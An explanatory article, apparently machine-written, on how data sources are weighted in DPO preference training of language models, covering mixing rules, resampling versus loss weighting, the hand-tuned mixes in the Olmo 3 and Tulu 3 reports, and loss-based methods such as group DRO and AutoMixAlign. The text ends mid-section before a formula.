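# Learned versus manually tuned source weights for preference training data

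## What a source weight does in preference training

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers to prompts. In preference training, the model learns from comparisons. Each example, called a preference pair, has a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has picked as better. The better answer is called chosen and the other rejected, and training makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

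A developer usually pools preference pairs from several sources, which are named datasets or domains such as chat, code, mathematics and safety, and these sources affect the model differently. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of five open preference datasets separately. One of them, Code-Preference-Pairs, raised the model's score on a set of programming problems (HumanEval) from 57.9 to 70.7 per cent, but lowered its score on a set of school science questions (ARC-Challenge) from 55.0 to 45.1. TuluDPO, a general-purpose set, raised both scores, to 67.2 and 57.9. A developer who wants the coding gain without the loss on science questions has to combine sources and decide what share of the training each one receives. That share is the source's weight. Either people or an algorithm can set the weights,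 and it is not obvious which does it better.

### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to learn from preference pairs, first fits a reward model that scores answers. It then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and is now a standard choice.

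The derivation is short. Suppose $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting model), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. The model that best trades reward against drift is then the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and with the results rescaled so that they add up to 1. In logarithms:

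$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, which nobody can afford to compute. Solved for the reward, this equation has two terms: $\beta$ times the gap between the answer's log probability under $\pi^*$ and under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The usual statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the model, the reference model and the pair:

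$$\ell(\theta; x, y^+, y^-) = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

In this formula, $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ measures how much further the model now separates the two answers than the reference model did. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training adds 5 to the log probability of the chosen answer and subtracts 15 from that of the rejected one, the margin reaches 2 and the loss drops to 0.13. Because the margin depends only on the difference between these two changes, it can grow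 even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the log probability of the rejected answer falls faster.

### From one pair to several sources

With $k$ sources $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_k$, the training objective is a weighted sum. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, write the standard practice as

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \sum_{z \in \mathcal{D}_i} \ell(\theta; z)$$

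where $z$ stands for one preference pair. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ multiplies a sum over the source and not an average, which is easy to overlook. If every $\alpha_i$ equals 1, each pair counts the same, and a source with thirty times as many pairs gets thirty times the say. To give source $i$ a share $w_i$ of the training, with the shares adding up to 1, one sets $\alpha_i = w_i / |\mathcal{D}_i|$, where $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the number of pairs in the source. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, a software framework for controlling training data, use the same conversion between a source's share and the weight of a single example.

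Two rules fix the shares without any trial runs. Size-proportional mixing pools everything, so that $w_i$ is the source's fraction of all pairs. Equal-share mixing gives each source $1/k$ whatever its size. A single formula connects them, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, use for translation and multilingual language modelling, where some languages have thousands of times more text than others:

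$$w_i = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_i|^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j |\mathcal{D}_j|^{1/\tau}}$$

At a "temperature" $\tau$ of 1 this is size-proportional mixing, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches equal shares.

To tune a mix by hand, people try several sets of weights, compare the results and keep the best. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports choosing its preference data mix this way. A learned mix comes from an algorithm that optimises a stated objective. *AutoMixAlign*, for instance, moves weight during training towards sources where the model lags.

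The word "uniform" is ambiguous in this literature because it can mean uniform over pairs or uniform over sources. Corrado and colleagues use "uniform weighting" for $\alpha_i = 1$, which is size-proportional mixing, but their "Standard Uniform" baseline samples every source with equal probability. Li and colleagues use "uniformly sampling" a combined dataset to mean size-proportional mixing, but later also describe a temperature of 100, which gives nearly equal shares, as uniform. *ACLArena* (2026), on training agents in several stages, calls the two rules Random-Mix and Balanced-Mix. It helps to check which rule the baseline follows before comparing a result across papers.

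### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 60,000 chat pairs, 10,000 code pairs and 2,000 safety pairs, but can train on only 20,000 pairs in total. Besides the two fixed rules, the developer could set a 50/30/20 split by hand.

| | Chat | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs available | 60,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Size-proportional share | 83.3% | 13.9% | 2.8% |
| Equal share | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
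| Hand-set share | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Pairs drawn, size-proportional | 16,667 | 2,778 | 556 |
| Pairs drawn, equal-share | 6,667 | 6,667 | 6,667 |
| Pairs drawn, hand-set | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Passes over the source, hand-set | 0.17 | 0.6 | 2 |

Under the hand-set split, the safety quota is 4,000 pairs but the source holds only 2,000, so the model trains on the whole safety set twice. It never trains on five-sixths of the chat data. Equal-share mixing is more extreme, with more than three passes over the safety set and only about a ninth of the chat pairs used. Size-proportional mixing repeats no pairs, but it includes only 556 safety pairs. A source's weight therefore sets both how much the source counts relative to the others and how often the model trains on each of its pairs.

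The hand-set 50/30/20 split is less arbitrary than it looks, because the temperature formula with $\tau = 4$ gives almost the same weights (48, 31 and 21 per cent). Someone who picks round numbers between weighting by size and weighting equally may land close to a one-parameter rule without knowing it. The split becomes hand-tuned only when the developer has trained with it and with some alternatives, and has kept it because it did better.

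### Multiplying the loss or drawing more often

A developer can give safety pairs a 20 per cent share in two ways. One is to draw them more often, until they make up a fifth of the training pairs. The other is to keep drawing from the pooled data in proportion to source size and multiply the loss of each safety pair. Each source's multiplier is its desired share divided by its share of the pool, which gives 7.2 for safety, 2.16 for code and 0.6 for chat. In 20,000 size-proportional draws, the 556 safety pairs then count as much as 4,000 unweighted pairs.

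Loss weighting and sampling by source give the same update on average, and Li and colleagues prove that the two objectives would be identical if each update used the whole dataset. But real training estimates each update from a small batch, and those estimates vary much more with loss weighting. In the example, a batch of 64 drawn from the pool would have fewer than two safety pairs on average, and about one batch in six would have none. Each safety pair that did appear would count as much as more than seven ordinary pairs. Drawing safety pairs at 20 per cent instead puts about 13 of them in a typical batch, each at ordinary strength.

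*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) quantifies the difference between sampling and loss weighting. If $f_i$ is a source's share of the pool and $w_i$ its desired share, the source's contribution to the mean squared size of a single-example update is multiplied by $w_i$ under sampling and by $w_i^2/f_i$ under loss weighting. In the three-source example, if all pairs have equal gradient size, the total is 1 under sampling and about 2.4 under loss weighting, of which safety contributes 1.44. In a toy problem with two possible solutions, where one group made up 10 per cent of the data but was meant to have 60 per cent of the weight, training left the better solution within a few steps under loss weighting but stayed there under sampling.

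The effect also appears at a more realistic scale. Li and colleagues trained a translation model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. Sampling cut the variance of the gradient's size between batches from 2.25 to 0.62, and the model learned Romanian faster. But when they paired Romanian with French and sampled at high temperatures, the model overfitted the small Romanian set before it had finished learning French. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. These experiments did not use preference data, and a preference run may last only a pass or two over its data, so it may end before the two methods converge.

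Sampling also makes better use of compute. Liang and colleagues point out that sampling takes effect before the batch is formed, whereas a loss multiplier applies only after the model has processed the example. With loss weighting in the three-source example, 83 per cent of the pairs the model processes are still chat pairs, each with its loss multiplied by 0.6.

In DPO, the gradient of the loss shrinks as a pair's margin grows. The first update on a safety pair normally raises its margin, so the second update on that pair is smaller. Two ordinary updates on one pair therefore add up to somewhat less than a single update at double strength, even without overfitting.

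### Nominal and effective weight

The gradient is the direction and size of the change that a pair asks for in the model's parameters. For one pair, the DPO loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales its size. The factor is 0.50 at a margin of 0 and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so other things equal, a source whose pairs are at margin 0 produces updates about four times as large as one whose pairs have reached 2. At a margin of −2, where the model prefers the rejected answer more than the reference model did, the factor is 0.88.

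These factors multiply the weights in the mix, though nobody chose them when choosing the mix. Suppose that partway through the 50/30/20 run the safety pairs have reached a margin of 2, perhaps because refusing a dangerous request is easy to learn, while the chat and code pairs are still near 0. The products of weight and factor are then 0.25 for chat, 0.15 for code and 0.024 for safety. Their shares of the total pull are 59, 35 and 6 per cent, so safety has an effective weight of 6 per cent although its nominal weight is still 20. To bring its share back up to 20 per cent, the developer would have to take about half of all draws from the safety pairs.

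A source that the model has already learned needs less training, and the shrinking factor shifts training toward pairs the model hasn't learned, so developers don't necessarily need to offset it. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model can degenerate. Plain DPO already reweights individual pairs during training, whatever mix the developer specified, and a mixing method for preference data works on top of that adjustment.

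The adjustment factor depends only on the margin, not on whether the label is right or the chosen answer is good. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs in their five datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the five, its scores matched the label on only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Some of the mismatch must be the reward model's own error, but where a label really is backwards, a model that has learned the right preference will have a negative margin on that pair. A mislabelled pair at −2 gets about seven times the weight of a correct one at +2, so a source with many wrong labels can gain effective weight as training goes on. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, found with a small 160-million-parameter model that low-quality answers hurt DPO more than they hurt the older method with a separate reward model.

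In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked how each pair's share of the gradient changed over three passes of DPO on a safety dataset. Early on, the gradient was spread fairly widely over the pairs in each batch. Later, a small fraction of the pairs accounted for much of it, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. They studied pairs within a single source, so the strength of the same shift between sources is a guess, but a source with many of these dominant pairs would probably gain a larger share of the gradient.

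Other things are not always equal, because the length of the bracketed term in the gradient also varies. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which each answer has a fixed list of features and the update follows the difference between the two lists. If the answers are nearly identical, that difference is tiny, so the margin grows slowly. The sigmoid factor then stays near one half, but the update is still small because the factor multiplies a tiny difference. HelpSteer, another of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, seems to be an example. The reward model gave the chosen and rejected answers in most of its pairs about the same score, and training on the dataset changed benchmark scores very little.

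Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks produced much larger gradients than others and so dominated joint training, even though the model did not improve more on them. They studied reinforcement learning, not DPO, so the size of the effect may differ. In DPO too, however, source weights of 50/30/20 fix how often the model sees each source but only loosely control how much each source changes it.

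This makes it hard to judge a set of weights by inspection, and it gives an algorithm that uses measurements from the training run a plausible advantage over a person who sets three weights beforehand. Whether the advantage is real depends on the baseline the learned mix is compared with. Against size-proportional mixing, an algorithm could win the three-source example just by raising safety above 2.8 per cent, a correction that is obvious from the counts. A hand-tuned mix already includes that correction and whatever else people learned from their trial runs. Beating a fixed rule shows that the weights matter and that the algorithm moves them in a useful direction. It is a separate and harder test for the algorithm to beat hand-tuned weights with a similar amount of computing.

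## How practitioners set the ratios by hand

To tune a preference mix by hand, developers train a model on a base mix and score it on a set of benchmarks. They then remove one source at a time, or greatly increase its share, and retrain from the same starting model to see which scores change. They use these results to choose a few candidate mixes, train on each one, compare the results with those from the base mix, and keep the mix they like best. *Olmo 3*, the December 2025 report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents this process for preference data in unusual detail, including the trials that made results worse.

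### The Olmo 3 trials

The team needed preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a model that answers directly without first writing out its reasoning. It kept the total amount of data fixed so that the trials compared only each source's share. It drew a base mix of 100,000 examples almost uniformly at random from its pool of prompts. This probably means that each prompt was equally likely to be drawn, in which case each source's share was roughly proportional to its size. The exception was WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, which the team limited to 35 per cent of the mix. It settled on this cap early and explains it only in a footnote: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too."

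The team ran seven removal trials from this base, each leaving out one domain, and three upsampling trials, each combining 50,000 examples from the base with 50,000 from a single domain. In the table, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench test programming, MATH is a set of competition problems, and AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare chat answers. The average covers these four benchmarks and five others.

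| Training mix | Average | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.1 | 70.0 | 13.8 | 56.2 | 29.8 |
| Base mix | 54.3 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Without code | 53.6 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 67.9 | 40.6 |
| Without math | 54.4 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 67.2 | 42.9 |
| Without science | 52.8 | 60.0 | 19.8 | 67.0 | 39.6 |
| Without chat | 53.1 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 67.6 | 39.3 |
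| Without instruction following | 50.3 | 48.3 | 18.7 | 66.3 | 34.8 |
| Without safety | 51.0 | 51.0 | 18.1 | 67.3 | 35.4 |
| Without miscellaneous prompts | 48.3 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 65.3 | 31.2 |
| Extra code | 51.1 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 65.9 | 36.3 |
| Extra math | 53.3 | 66.7 | 17.5 | 66.4 | 42.6 |
| Extra chat | 53.0 | 68.3 | 15.6 | 65.7 | 44.7 |

Adding code prompts cut HumanEval+ from 68.5 to 51.7, whereas removing code cut it only to 65.9. LiveCodeBench, the other programming test, rose by one point with the extra code. Extra math prompts lowered MATH from 67.3 to 66.4, and extra chat prompts lowered AlpacaEval, the chat test, from 45.4 to 44.7. None of the upsampling trials beat the base on average. Of the removal trials, only the one without math did, by 0.1 points.

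The extra code pairs themselves, rather than the dilution of other data, probably caused most of the drop in HumanEval+ in the code upsampling trial. If code made up 15 per cent of the base, the trial raised it to 57.5 per cent and halved the share of everything else. HumanEval+ depended heavily on some of that other data, falling to 51.0 without the safety prompts and to 38.6 without the miscellaneous ones. But the trials with extra math and extra chat halved the shares of those same sources, and HumanEval+ stayed at 66.7 and 68.3. The difference could still be noise if the score varies a great deal from run to run, and the team published only one score per mix.

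The team's explanation is that a pair built from a code prompt doesn't necessarily teach coding. For many of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. The two answers can differ in length, layout and tone as well as correctness, and DPO trains the model toward whatever distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. Adding code prompts may therefore mostly teach the model something other than coding.

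Other experiments in *Olmo 3* fit this explanation. For pairs ranked by a GPT-4.1 judge, the team made sure that weaker models wrote some of the answers and then always rejected the worst one. These two changes raised the average on the same nine benchmarks from 55.4 to 57.4, and combining the judged pairs with the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4. In supervised fine-tuning, the subject of the data sometimes predicted the gain much better. Adding instruction-following examples to a base mix raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4. Even there, though, two attempts to swap in different code data both lowered the HumanEval+ score.

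The team then wrote nine candidate mixes by hand, relying on what it calls expert intuition gained from the trials. It reports that these mixes outperformed the base but does not give the margin, and it chose the final mix by experiment. It concluded from the trials that every domain was useful for something, but that the exact best ratios were hard to work out systematically. *Olmo 3* describes no learned mix at this stage, although the same laboratory used a learned method, *Olmix* (2026), for the pretraining data.

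### Tuning the amount of data

The team treated the total number of pairs as a separate setting. As it trained on more of the Qwen pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still improving at that point. In a single pass of DPO, more pairs mean more updates away from the reference model, so dataset size also determines when training stops, and no single stopping point suited every task.

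The team therefore tried several dataset sizes and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the model) and used its development benchmarks to choose between them. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model used 260,000 pairs, 2.6 times as many as the base mix. Carrying the shares over assumes that the mix that performs best at 100,000 pairs also performs best at 260,000. That may not hold, because scores on different tasks peak at different dataset sizes.

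*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier recipe from the same laboratory, had found larger datasets more straightforwardly helpful, provided the extra pairs came with new prompts. Scores on several measures rose as the number of unique prompts grew. *Tulu 3* also took about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and formed more pairs from the existing answers to each prompt. Increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 this way left average performance about the same and slightly lowered some scores. Anyone who wants to give a small source a large weight may therefore gain little from new pairings of its existing answers.

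### The final mix and its reuse

*Olmo 3* lists how many prompts each dataset contributes to the final Instruct mix and to the mix for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering. Adding up these counts by domain gives the following shares.

| Domain | Instruct pairs | Instruct share | Think share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instruction following | 72,465 | 27.9% | 32.7% |
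| Code | 41,647 | 16.0% | 11.7% |
| Science | 35,008 | 13.5% | 10.6% |
| Math | 27,089 | 10.4% | 9.7% |
| Safety | 26,671 | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| Prompts not used in supervised fine-tuning | 23,181 | 8.9% | 16.9% |
| Other | 17,338 | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 10,000 | 3.8% | – |
| Multilingual | 6,523 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Total | 259,922 | 100% | 100% |

Most of these prompts came from the team's supervised fine-tuning data, so the sizes of the supervised sources roughly show what size-proportional mixing would have produced. Among the domains that appear in both datasets, which excludes material such as tool use and logic puzzles, science rises from 7 per cent of the supervised prompts to 15 per cent of the preference pairs. Safety rises from 8 to 12 per cent, while math falls from 19 to 12, code from 23 to 18, and multilingual prompts from 7 to 3. The combined share of chat and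 instruction following hardly changes. After some twenty training runs, no domain's share differed from its share of the supervised prompts by more than a factor of about two and a half.

A filter meant to limit verbosity may also have shifted the shares. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the chosen answer in a pair is often the longer one, and the model trained on these pairs learns to be verbose. To counter this in the Instruct data, the team dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens (word fragments). In the unfiltered data, a fifth of the pairs had a chosen answer more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. The filter may be why WildChat supplies only 12 per cent of the final Instruct pairs, against 20 per cent of the Think pairs.

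The team didn't repeat the whole loop for the Think model, because experiments with long reasoning traces require far more computing. It took the three best prompt mixes from the Instruct trials, generated new answers with the reasoning versions of the two Qwen models, and kept the mix that scored best. It then retuned the learning rate and dataset size, settling on 150,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model and 200,000 for the 32-billion one. This approach saves a lot of computing, but it is in slight tension with the team's own finding about code. If the contrast between the two answers determines what the model learns from a pair, new answers could change which prompt mix is best, and the team would notice only if the new best mix was among the three it tried.

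### Judgements that no benchmark supplied

The team set the WildChat cap based on a person's experience of reading the data. It also filtered out or reduced some kinds of WildChat prompts, such as image requests and excess simple greetings, because the model behaved better afterwards in informal checks. In these checks, which the team calls "vibe tests", it asked each candidate model a series of questions and judged the answers by reading them.

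These checks could override the benchmark scores. In choosing among the preference-trained Instruct models, the team compared models trained with different limits on the length gap. Those that gave shorter answers did worse on MATH and AIME, where longer answers help, but better in almost all the informal checks, and the team deliberately put usability first. It then started reinforcement learning from two models, the one with the best average and one with a slightly lower average that did better in the informal checks. Models trained with the length limit also ended up stronger on the benchmarks after reinforcement learning. An algorithm that optimised the benchmark average at the preference stage would have had no basis for putting usability first.

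People also choose which benchmarks go into the average, and a learned mix would be optimized for the same average. In a half-joking appendix, the team says it doesn't love the style of models that score well on AlpacaEval, but defends using it because a high score brings a small laboratory attention and few other benchmarks test ordinary conversation. AlpacaEval makes up a ninth of the average in the mixing trials, and its score varied more between mixes than most of the others.

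### Tulu 3 and Llama 2

The Tulu 3 team had followed a simpler version of the loop a year earlier. It started with 116,355 pairs built on prompts from supervised fine-tuning, then tested which other sources to add, including either all of a source's pairs or none. The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs, of which 43 per cent came from the starting set, 24 per cent from prompts with added formatting or content constraints, and 15 per cent from UltraFeedback. The team chose the sources by hand but did not tune these shares, which followed from the sources' sizes.

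Fourteen published results from these trials have averages between 60.54 and 62.27. The mix with the highest average left out Persona IF, a set of about 20,000 pairs written to teach precise instruction following. The combination of sources that matches the final 8-billion-parameter mix came second, at 61.99. The team included Persona IF despite the slightly lower average because it clearly improved IFEval. Two companion sets for math and code did not improve the scores they targeted and slightly lowered the average, so the team dropped both. There was therefore trouble with code data before Olmo 3, though with different pairs and a different starting model.

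*Tulu 3* also shows that testing at only one learning rate can lead developers to pick the worse mix. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the team compared an earlier, generally reliable mix with the one it eventually adopted. The earlier mix scored higher at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ (72.7 to 71.1), but the adopted mix scored higher at 2 × 10⁻⁷ (74.4 to 71.2) and had the best score overall. Because the ranking of two mixes can depend on settings unrelated to the data, a fair comparison requires tuning those settings for each mix.

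Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is an example from before DPO became common. Its developers used preference pairs to train two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and mixed the data differently for each. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness pairs, plus equal parts of Meta's safety pairs and public datasets. The safety model was trained on a 90/10 mix of safety and helpfulness data. The developers chose these mixes "after extensive experimentation" but don't report how many runs they did.

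Meta's developers included 10 per cent helpfulness data in the safety model's training mix because it especially helped the model judge pairs in which both answers were safe. Such pairs made up 47 per cent of Meta's safety data, and annotators presumably had to choose between the answers on some other basis, such as usefulness. A little helpfulness data would teach the model to do the same. The developers also kept the public datasets, which had mainly served to get the project started. They had seen no harm from them and thought the variety might make it harder for the language model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This was a guess about a failure that had not happened, and they could not have drawn it from a validation score.

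### Ratios in 2026 reports

Some developers choose a ratio to suit the model's purpose and don't report trying others. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which presents a family of models for Hebrew and English, aimed for equal parts of each language. It sampled 150,000 English pairs from Tulu 3's mix for its 70-billion-parameter model and translated them. A few thousand pairs added to teach particular behaviour, including what the model should call itself, brought the final set to 260,000 examples. The even split was set by hand but, as far as the paper reports, not tuned. The proportions among the English sources still depend on Tulu 3's tuning, because random sampling roughly preserves them.

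Olmo 3's mix has also been reused. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a model with a different architecture, used the identical preference data in a preliminary version. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, took prompts from the Olmo 3 Instruct set but replaced the answers. It used an online form of DPO, in which the model being trained writes several new answers to each prompt and a judge model picks a good one and a bad one. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, while ordinary DPO on fixed answers left it at 80.0. Reusing a set of prompt shares therefore doesn't necessarily reproduce their effect.

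In supervised fine-tuning, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a clear example of weights that people set by importance. The Japanese developers repeated a small safety dataset 16 times, a dataset about the model's identity 8 times, and one about system instructions 5 times. Even after 16 repetitions, the safety dataset supplied only about 0.2 per cent of the training tokens. A repetition factor is therefore a poor guide to a source's influence unless one also knows the source's original size.

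The half-and-half trial is also used outside preference data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied it to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses selected higher-quality text. The developers tested each new source by mixing it in equal parts with the mixture from their previous large run. They used smaller models and shorter runs, and watched for sudden jumps in the loss as well as changes in benchmark scores. When they found a jump, they inspected the batches behind it. This sometimes led to a new filter for bad data, so a manual trial could improve a source as well as help set its weight.

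### What the loop costs

The Olmo 3 team trained at least twenty models to choose its Instruct shares, counting the base, the ten trials and the nine candidates but not its searches over dataset size, learning rate and answer length. *Olmo 3* doesn't give a separate cost for the mixing trials, but figures from *Tulu 3* allow a rough estimate. Tulu 3's final 8-billion-parameter run took 10 hours on 8 Nvidia H100 processors for 271,409 pairs, or about 30 processor-hours per 100,000 pairs. Twenty runs on 100,000 pairs each would take about 600 processor-hours, or $1,200 at the $2 an hour that the Olmo 3 team uses in its accounts. The actual cost could be several times higher because Olmo 3 allowed much longer answers, and the estimate leaves out generating the pairs and evaluating the models. The $1,200 is still a tiny fraction of the $2.75 million that the team estimates for training the 32-billion-parameter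 Think model.

Trials cost more on larger models. The final 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 run took 19 hours on 64 processors, so twenty full runs at that scale would need about 24,000 processor-hours and cost nearly $50,000. The Tulu 3 team did most of its mixing trials on the 8-billion-parameter model. Using DPO also reduced the cost. In one comparison, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. If each trial cost fourteen times as much, people would try far fewer mixes.

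Seven domains with shares in steps of 10 per cent can form 8,008 mixes, so twenty runs test very few of them, and trials that change one domain at a time can miss effects that appear only when two change together. In *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds that manual search over preference sources becomes expensive and is unlikely to capture the interactions. They used an automatic search instead, starting with mixes scattered around one that people had specified by hand.

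## Reweighting sources during training according to their loss

Hand tuning takes a full training run for each mix tested, while loss-based reweighting is meant to find the weights within one run. The algorithm measures the model's loss on each source during training and raises the weight of the sources where the model is doing badly. "Badly" is hard to define because some of the loss on a source may remain no matter how long the model trains.

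### Group DRO

The idea comes from work on classifiers that do well on average but fail on rare groups of examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest one:

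$$\min_\theta \max_i L_i(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss on group $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest item. The right-hand side is more useful because the weights can change gradually. After each batch, the algorithm multiplies every weight by $e^{\eta L_i}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so a group whose loss stays high gains weight. It then updates the model on the weighted loss.

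In one test, the model learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using 4,795 training photographs, only 56 of which showed a waterbird against a land background. Ordinary training reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average but 60.0 per cent on the worst group. Group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0 per cent.

Without early stopping or some other strong regularization, group DRO could do no better than ordinary training. On a dataset of celebrity faces, both methods scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group when they ran to convergence. By then the model fitted almost every training image, so the loss was near zero in every group and no longer gave group DRO a basis for weighting one group above another. With early stopping, group DRO scored 88.3 per cent and ordinary training scored 25.0 per cent.

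Preference training has a similar weakness, because a model that goes over a small safety source several times may memorise the pairs. Its training loss on that source will then be low whether or not it has learned to handle new safety prompts, and a rule that follows training loss would cut the source's weight too early. In the bird data, Sagawa and colleagues found that even with strong regularisation, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To correct for this, they added $C/\sqrt{n_i}$ to each group's loss, where $n_i$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune, so that small groups keep some extra weight.

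### Why raw loss misleads

A source can also have a high loss because its labels are noisy. Suppose annotators got a quarter of the labels in a chat source backwards, at random. On new pairs the best a model can do is to give the recorded label a probability of 0.75, and its average loss is then 0.56. DPO starts at 0.69, so training can remove only 0.13. Suppose too that a code source has clean labels, and that a model trained on it alone reaches a loss of 0.10. Partway through a joint run, the losses might look like this:

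| | Chat (noisy) | Code (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Attainable loss | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Excess loss | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Group DRO on the raw losses would keep moving weight to chat, where the model has almost nothing left to learn. Using the excess loss (the current loss minus the attainable loss) would move weight to code instead. An error rate of a quarter is not extreme for this example, given how often the reward model disagreed with the labels in Djuhera and colleagues' datasets.

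Difficulty has the same effect as noise. If a task's loss stays high even for the best available model, a worst-case objective keeps prioritizing that task and neglects others that could still improve. Corrado and colleagues give this as their reason for using excess loss. In DPO, raw loss also starts out the same for every pair, so at first it provides no information about the sources.

Xie and colleagues brought excess loss into data mixing in 2023 with DoReMi, a method for pretraining. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A comparison model is first trained on all the sources together to show what losses are attainable. A small proxy model then trains with group DRO on its excess losses, the amounts by which its losses exceed the comparison model's. DoReMi averages the proxy's source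 weights over the whole run, and the large model trains on that average as a fixed mix.

DoReMi has to average its weights because they vary widely from batch to batch. In pretraining, the model usually sees each text only once, so each loss measurement is noisy and can't be repeated. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed a smoother, Bayesian version. They compared both methods with manual weights by training models with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. Over 13 benchmarks, DoReMi averaged 47.94, the Bayesian version 48.50 and the manual weights 45.75. But a model trained on only one source, a collection of web pages, scored 47.83. The manual mix was evidently weak for these benchmarks, and training on that single source gave nearly all of DoReMi's improvement over it.

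### How AutoMixAlign applies excess loss to DPO

*AutoMixAlign* applies the idea to preference data. It first trains one specialist model per source, using DPO on that source alone. It then computes each specialist's loss on every pair in its own source and stores that loss with the pair. The specialists aren't used again, so they take up no memory during the main run.

The main run trains a single generalist model, which should ideally match every specialist on the specialist's own source. Corrado and colleagues turn this goal into a quantity that training can minimise, the clipped excess loss of a pair $z$ from source $i$:

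$$e_i(\theta; z) = \max\{\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta_i; z),\; 0\}$$

Here $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the generalist's DPO loss on the pair and $\ell(\theta_i; z)$ is the specialist's stored loss. The generalist then minimises the average clipped excess loss of its worst source:

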